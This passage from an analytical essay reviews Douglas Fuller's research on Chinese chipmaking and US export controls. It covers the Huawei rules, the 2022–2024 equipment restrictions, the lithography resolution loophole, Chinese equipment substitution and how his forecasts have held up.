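Beijing may have found a use for the waste without having planned it. In the same publication that reports the idea of intentional inefficiency, Chang writes that the central government did not necessarily want overcapacity, which he sees as an inevitable by-product of local officials' incentives. He also says that redundant investment slowed the growth of national champions, and that Beijing has responded by centralising. The third tranche of the Big Fund gives local governments a much smaller role and favours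 a few large companies, including SMIC and the memory maker YMTC.

A tournament also requires weak firms to fail, but soft budget constraints keep them alive. Mergers can also save a weak firm by absorbing it into a stronger one. Meanwhile, Beijing has shielded the winners from foreign competition. In November 2025 it began requiring state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips, and projects less than 30 per cent complete had to remove any foreign chips. These orders give Chinese designers the customers they need to improve, but they also mean that designers lose fewer sales if their chips are worse than Nvidia's.

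### How the finding has held up

Fuller's chapter described an industry with "little prospect" of reaching the frontier, but Chinese companies have advanced further since 2019 than it led readers to expect. In February 2024 he told a seminar that China's policy towards the industry had been "quite successful" and that the country could now make 5 nm chips, according to Jesus College, Cambridge's *China and the global semiconductor industry*.

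The two judgements are easier to reconcile if one separates making a chip from making it competitively. TSMC and Samsung were already mass-producing 5 nm chips when Fuller wrote his 2021 article, so China was at least three years behind even on his generous 2024 account. *How Innovative Is China in Semiconductors?* (Ezell, August 2024) put the gap in high-volume production of leading-edge logic chips, which process data, at about five years. Fuller's point about low returns had held up better than his pessimism about technology. SMIC's gross margin in 2024, the share of revenue left after production costs, was 18 per cent, against 56 per cent at TSMC.

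Memory chips are the harder case for Fuller. YMTC makes flash memory, which stores data when the power is off, and CXMT makes DRAM, the working memory of computers. Both grew with heavy state funding. In late 2022 the analysis firm TechInsights found a YMTC chip with 232 layers of memory cells in a consumer drive, which made YMTC one of the first companies in the world to sell such a chip. By 2025 CXMT was the fourth-largest DRAM maker, though with only about 4 per cent of global sales. Ezell still judged in 2024 that Chinese firms trailed in memory overall.

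CXMT and YMTC both hired engineers with foreign experience, as the hybrids had, but their money came largely from the Chinese state, so they are a fairly direct test of Fuller's claim that disciplined finance makes the difference. YMTC's progress in particular counts against that claim. Fuller could respond that CXMT lost money every year from 2022 to 2024. But many Korean and Taiwanese memory makers also lost money for years, and in Korea the state's patience eventually led to success.

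The record is poorer when measured against Beijing's own goals. Monique Chu of the University of Southampton told the Cambridge seminar that Made in China 2025, the industrial plan of 2015, aimed for domestic production to reach 70 per cent by 2025. Duchâtel and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that chips were the only one of the plan's ten priority areas to have missed its targets. They add that analysts disagree about whether American restrictions caused this or China is taking longer to catch up. Li Xianjun of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences expects full domestic capability for processes below 22 nm by 2030, along with breakthroughs at 3 to 5 nm.

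Whether Fuller is right may depend on more than subsidies. In *Industrial policy in the global semiconductor sector*, Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues (2026) find that chipmaking knowledge spreads across borders, probably through customers and suppliers that work with foundries in several countries. These companies can withhold their best technology from a foundry, either by choice or because their governments require it. A foundry cut off from them has to learn more on its own.

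## Analyses of US export controls on chipmaking

A chokepoint is an input that few firms supply and that buyers cannot quickly replace, so a government with power over those firms can stop a foreign company from making a product that needs it. The United States has based its chip policy towards China on chokepoints since 2019, and much of Fuller's writing for policymakers is about how well they work. In 2021 he thought this depended largely on how many companies the export controls covered. By the end of 2023 he was more concerned with whether officials enforced them.

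### The gap in the Huawei controls

In May 2019 the US Commerce Department added Huawei to its Entity List of organisations that need a licence to receive controlled American technology. The Trump administration wanted to stop Huawei from supplying 5G networks worldwide. A year earlier American controls had nearly put ZTE out of business, and officials assumed the same approach would work on Huawei. But Huawei could design its own advanced chips, and the Entity List did not cover most of the chips it bought.

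Fuller explained in his 2021 article that the rules applied to American software and to hardware produced in the United States, but not to hardware made abroad for American companies. Qualcomm could design a chip entirely in the United States, pay TSMC to manufacture it in Taiwan, and sell it to Huawei without a licence. The regulations dated from a time when companies rarely divided production in this way.

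The department proposed a fix in May 2020, a revision of the Foreign Direct Product Rule, and completed it that August. The rule extends American controls to some goods that foreign companies make with American technology. Under the revision, foundries worldwide needed a licence to make chips for Huawei with American machines. All the advanced foundries used such machines, so Huawei lost access to TSMC. However, Huawei had stockpiled enough of some chips to last up to eighteen months.

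The United States had a strong position in both inputs it chose. The three main suppliers of EDA software had about 73 per cent of the world market in 2018. To get this figure, Fuller added the 60 per cent held by American-owned firms to the 13 per cent held by Mentor Graphics, which the German company Siemens owned. He included Mentor because most of its technology came from the United States and was therefore subject to American controls.

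American firms had 52 per cent of the chipmaking equipment market and were the only makers of four types of fabrication equipment. The second fact matters more, because a large market share is not a chokepoint if buyers can get the same machines from other suppliers. However, the companies told Fuller that Japanese competitors were a threat, or could become one, in virtually every area they dominated. The weakness of EDA software, Fuller told Kuo in 2023, is that people can copy it.

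### Why wider controls might weaken themselves

Fuller argued in 2021 that wider controls would give more firms a reason to replace American technology. An alternative supply chain is expensive to build and costs about the same however many customers it serves. American industry insiders told him that they had war-gamed building an advanced factory without controlled American equipment and estimated it would take four to six years. TSMC had little reason to attempt this for Huawei alone, because Apple and other customers could use the capacity. If the United States cut off much of the Chinese industry, suppliers would lose far more sales by complying, and the alternative might become worth building.

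Some American companies were already looking for ways to keep selling. In May 2020 KLA's chief executive told investors that the company, which makes process-control machines, would consider moving more production to Southeast Asia.

Fuller expected President Biden to keep the Huawei controls or loosen them. He pointed to Biden's choice of commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, who had criticised Huawei's listing before retreating from her remarks. Instead, the administration introduced controls on advanced chipmaking throughout China in October 2022. Their introduction did not refute his argument about wider controls, but made it possible to test.

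The alliance behind the controls held together better than Fuller had feared. In Nikkei Asia's *U.S. Controls on China Chip Tech will Crack if Tightened too Far* (2022), he warned that restricting older equipment could split the United States from its partners. The Netherlands and Japan instead announced their own controls in 2023, which Kilcrease (2025), in *Choking on Export Controls*, calls a political success. Fuller's 2021 article partly explains this outcome. Governments outside China were subsidising new chip factories, so equipment makers had other customers. The United States could also put pressure on the Dutch company ASML because its machines contained American parts. But the Dutch rules did not cover most older lithography machines, so Fuller's warning about restricting older equipment remains largely untested.

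The evidence is stronger for his claim that foreign suppliers would gain from American controls. In the short term, American chip exports fell, while the EU and Japan exported more chipmaking equipment. Some of this increase probably came from Chinese companies buying before the Dutch and Japanese controls took effect, so it may not reflect a lasting change of supplier. Asia Society's *Rethinking the Small Yard, High Fence* also argues that the equipment controls did major collateral damage to American technology companies.

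Narrow controls can also cause substitution. Huawei claimed that by 2023 it had replaced more than 13,000 components and redesigned over 4,000 circuit boards, according to ITIF's *Backfire* (2025). A company facing an embargo has a reason to do this even if the rules affect few others. Fuller's argument is better at explaining why the company's suppliers and competitors might help than why the company itself would seek substitutes.

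### From breadth to enforcement

The October 2022 rules restricted equipment for making chips at or beyond these thresholds:

- 16 or 14 nm for logic chips
- 18 nm half-pitch for DRAM, where half-pitch is half the distance between repeated lines
- 128 layers for flash memory

The controls also barred American people and companies from helping Chinese firms make such chips unless they had a licence, even if the equipment came from other countries. Commerce officials said that only American firms supplied eleven kinds of machine essential to an advanced factory.

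Fuller initially argued that the equipment controls had become "especially effective as loopholes have been closed" in *Export Controls Effectively Constrain China's Advance in Microchip Production* (2023), a brief for the Danish Institute for International Studies. The brief came out at the end of August, the same week that Huawei released the Mate 60 Pro, a phone with a 7 nm chip made by SMIC.

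By November Fuller had changed his mind. In *Tech War or Phony War* (2023), he described American licensing as "surprisingly loose" and called the phone chip a direct result of it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that issues the licences, had approved many sales that its own technical standards should have ruled out. SMIC also obtained machines and spare parts through indirect channels. Sales by Applied Materials and Lam Research dropped after the controls began, then rose sharply in the third quarter of 2023.

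That surge also contradicted one of his forecasts. In July, Fuller (2023) reported in *Navigating the Chip War* that private data suggested China might spend only $13 billion on chipmaking equipment that year, a steep drop. Four months later, he described the year's sales as very strong.

Loose licensing cannot fully explain the phone chip, because TechInsights had identified a 7 nm chip from SMIC in July 2022, before the broad controls existed. According to Fuller's August brief, SMIC had been using machines that American companies made in Southeast Asia, which the rules then allowed. Licences granted later may explain how SMIC made enough chips for a popular phone, but not how it learned the 7 nm process.

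Much of the evidence about licensing is also hard to check. Fuller cites one anonymous source close to American equipment makers, interviewed in September 2023, for the claim that BIS was approving licences widely. He cites an interview on the same day for an allegation that industry insiders wrote some standards so that no existing machine would meet them. Most of his market figures come from an investment bank report that he could not name. People in the industry have good reasons to avoid speaking publicly. The rise in sales is consistent with what they told him, but it does not show which licences BIS should have refused.

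BIS was much stricter with the memory maker YMTC than with SMIC. Fuller thought this was probably because BIS had added YMTC to the Entity List in December 2022. SMIC was also on the list, but its listing was narrower, covering equipment for 10 nm and below.

Controls on finished AI chips had worked less well from the start. Nvidia designed versions for China that fell just below the performance limits, and Alibaba and Baidu bought them in large numbers. Chinese companies could also rent computing power abroad, which the rules did not cover.

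### The lithography calculation

Fuller takes his clearest example of a badly written rule from *Litho World & Commerce*, an article for the newsletter ChinaTalk by Graphien, a pseudonymous author with decades in the chip industry. The example concerns immersion machines, the most capable kind of DUV lithography equipment, which put water between the lens and the wafer to print finer lines.

The smallest feature a lithography machine can print follows from a standard formula:

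resolution = k₁ × wavelength / numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures the range of angles over which the lens can gather light. The factor k₁ reflects how blurred an image the process can tolerate, so it depends partly on the engineers' skill. The October 2022 rule covered machines with a resolution of 45 nm or less, but it also told exporters to calculate that resolution with a k₁ of 0.35. An immersion machine uses light of 193 nm and can have an aperture of 1.35, which gives:

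0.35 × 193 / 1.35 ≈ 50 nm

By this rule's calculation, the machine was not advanced enough to need a licence. In practice, engineers can lower k₁ to about 0.27 and print 38 nm features. If the rule had set k₁ at 0.31, the calculated feature size would have been about 44 nm and the machine would have needed a licence.

The Dutch rules of June 2023 had the opposite flaw. They used a k₁ of 0.25, which is lower than these machines can achieve and gives about 36 nm. Read literally, the rules would have banned all immersion machines, but the Dutch did not enforce them that way.

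They relied instead on a limit for overlay, the error in lining up one printed layer with another. Overlay matters because making a 7 nm chip with DUV takes three or four exposures for some layers, and each has to line up with the last. The Dutch restricted machines with an error of 1.5 nm or less when both layers went through the same machine. This still allowed ASML to sell its 1980Di, which chipmakers had used for 10 nm logic.

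In October 2023 the United States raised the limit to 2.4 nm, which covered the 1980Di too. It also claimed authority over foreign lithography machines with any American content, whereas the previous threshold had been 25 per cent. Fuller thought these rules, if enforced, could hold Chinese logic chips at 14 nm. He expected ASML to respond by selling the 1980Di with software that limited its accuracy.

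Graphien was less sure that restricting the machines would limit which chips could be made. A factory can improve overlay by working more slowly and measuring more often, though this reduces output. Ordinary companies avoid doing so because it makes their chips too expensive, but a state-backed foundry with a guaranteed customer may accept the cost.

### What Chinese equipment makers could replace

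Chinese suppliers' share of domestic foundries' purchases of deposition equipment rose from 8.5 per cent in 2020 to 25 per cent in the first ten months of 2022. This is one of the strongest signs of substitution in Fuller's 2023 work. Nearly all of the increase came before the October 2022 controls could have any effect, so it is better evidence of a response to the Huawei measures and to Chinese subsidies.

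Most of the progress was in factories that made simpler chips. The table uses Fuller's figures to show how much of their equipment three chipmakers bought from Chinese suppliers.

| Buyer | Main products | Period | Etching | Deposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YMTC | Advanced flash memory | 2021 | 21% | 10% |
| Huahong | Mostly older-generation chips | Jan–Oct 2022 | 38% | 14% |
| GTA | Power and analogue chips | Jan–Oct 2022 | 87% | 53% |

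The YMTC figures are from a year earlier, which somewhat exaggerates the contrast. GTA is also under state control and may have chosen local machines for political reasons. But Huahong and GTA made their purchases in the same months, and the difference between them is still large.

Chinese firms had made little progress in lithography or process control. No chip factory was using machines from Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), the main Chinese lithography company, for mass production, despite repeated predictions of a breakthrough in the news. Process control is hard for new suppliers to enter because a faulty inspection machine can ruin a factory's yield, so buyers avoid unproven suppliers. In a survey by the bank UBS that Fuller cites in the DIIS brief, 97 per cent of respondents expected Chinese firms to break through in non-critical equipment within three years, but only 3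 per cent expected this in critical equipment.

Reuters used data from Huatai, a Chinese investment bank, to report a more optimistic estimate that local suppliers had won almost half of all equipment orders in the first eight months of 2023. Fuller checked Huatai's report and found that it left out most of the advanced factories and counted machines regardless of price, so a cheap cleaning machine counted as much as a lithography scanner.

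He thought equipment makers also risked a "Galapagos effect", in which they would develop in isolation and fall further behind the rest of the world. Equipment companies learn from their customers. KLA, for instance, uses data from the most advanced factories to make its machines more precise, but a supplier that sells only to older Chinese factories gets no such data.

Fuller considered the counterexample of satellites, where American controls had helped to create a capable Chinese industry. But China could buy satellite technology from other countries, and a state-owned company could organise most of the work itself. Chipmaking equipment, by contrast, comes mainly from three countries that had all agreed to controls, and its makers depend on close contact with leading chipmakers. This is a good reason to expect slow progress, though Fuller underestimates what a company such as SMIC or YMTC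 can teach its suppliers once it has few foreign ones left.

### Three scenarios and what followed

In November 2023 Fuller set out what would happen at three levels of enforcement:

- **Strict controls:** SMIC's advanced machines would wear out without servicing, pushing it back from 7 nm to 14 nm. The DRAM maker CXMT would probably not reach 18 nm.
- **Some licensing:** SMIC could maintain its 7 nm production and perhaps expand it, and CXMT could reach 18 nm. SMIC might even manage 5 nm with the machines it had.
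- **Loose licensing:** Chinese firms could make these chips on a much larger scale.

Fuller thought loose licensing was much less likely than the other two possibilities. In September 2024, he saw evidence of "significant success" in limiting the expansion of advanced chipmaking in China for the next decade (Fuller, 2024, *From broad unilateralism to narrow multilateralism in semiconductor chip controls*).

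ChinaTalk's *Biden's Final Export Control Salvo* disagreed, judging that the controls were not slowing Chinese progress in advanced chips as intended. It gave the administration's December 2024 revisions a C+. Those revisions addressed several weaknesses Fuller had identified. As he explains in his chapter for Qiao-Franco and colleagues, they restricted some machines needed for repeated patterning, regardless of the node the buyer planned to use them for. They also closed the gap that had let American companies supply China from factories in Southeast Asia.

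SMIC has not fallen back to 14 nm. A study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, found that SMIC had overcome a bottleneck in 7 nm production by acquiring American deposition and other machines, according to Wccftech's *China's Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions*. *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, another Washington think tank, estimates that China's several hundred DUV machines can almost certainly print millions of high-end logic dies (unpackaged chips) in 2026, which Huawei will put into AI processors.

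This is closest to Fuller's middle scenario, or somewhat beyond it, and it makes his 2024 verdict look too confident. He could reply that the controls were meant to make advanced chips expensive for China, not to prevent it from making them, and SMIC's low profit margin is consistent with higher costs. But almost any control would succeed by that standard. A better test is whether the costs are high enough to limit how much computing power China can build, and judging that requires reliable figures for yield and performance as well as the number of dies.

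Fuller's emphasis on enforcement has held up better. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* attributes some of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek's success to failures in how the United States implemented earlier controls. It nevertheless argues that controls can work if Washington stops large-scale chip smuggling and keeps Huawei and SMIC from offering a viable alternative. CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* adds that restrictions are not enough by themselves.

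China may eventually remove the lithography chokepoint. In December 2025 Reuters reported that Chinese engineers had built a prototype EUV machine that generated the necessary light but had not yet produced working chips. In 2023 Fuller thought SMEE was still years from a factory-ready version of the older immersion technology. His doubts were about the step from laboratory to factory, so a prototype does not prove him wrong. ASML shipped its first EUV development machines in 2006, but chipmakers did not use the technology in volume until 2019.

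The US has restricted more entities while loosening some limits on chip sales. The Entity List grew from fewer than 1,000 entries in 2019 to about 3,300 in March 2025, according to *Export Controls Beyond Security*. Yet in December 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would approve sales to China of Nvidia's H200, the most powerful AI chip it had allowed there. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire argues that Huawei cannot catch up with Nvidia and that the controls should remain. A summit between Trump and Xi in May 2026 did little to clarify future policy.

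Fuller has consistently opposed extending the equipment controls to older-generation chips, which are used in cars, appliances and industrial machines. China's share of world production of these chips rose from 17 per cent in 2015 to about 31 per cent at the end of 2023, according to Rhodium Group's *Thin Ice*. In the 2023 brief, he called broader controls "excessively punitive mission creep", and in a later opinion piece he recommended "targeted measures" instead. He expected China's expansion to meet resistance anyway, because Europe, Japan and the United States were reluctant to buy the Chinese electric cars that would use many of the chips.

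AEI wants the United States and its allies to stop China from buying and upgrading older lithography machines. These restrictions would directly test Fuller's 2022 warning, because ASML would lose sales that the Dutch government has so far allowed. AEI's case is stronger than it would have been in 2022 because those machines now make advanced chips as well as simple ones.

In the 2026 chapter, Fuller applies his argument about breadth to companies inside China. The equipment maker NAURA could benefit from Chinese restrictions on rare earth exports because it would pay less for these materials than its foreign competitors. Such companies have a reason to support further separation from the West. Fuller advises the Dutch government to emphasise what other Chinese industries would lose, and suggests continued sales by ASML could slow China's efforts to replace it.
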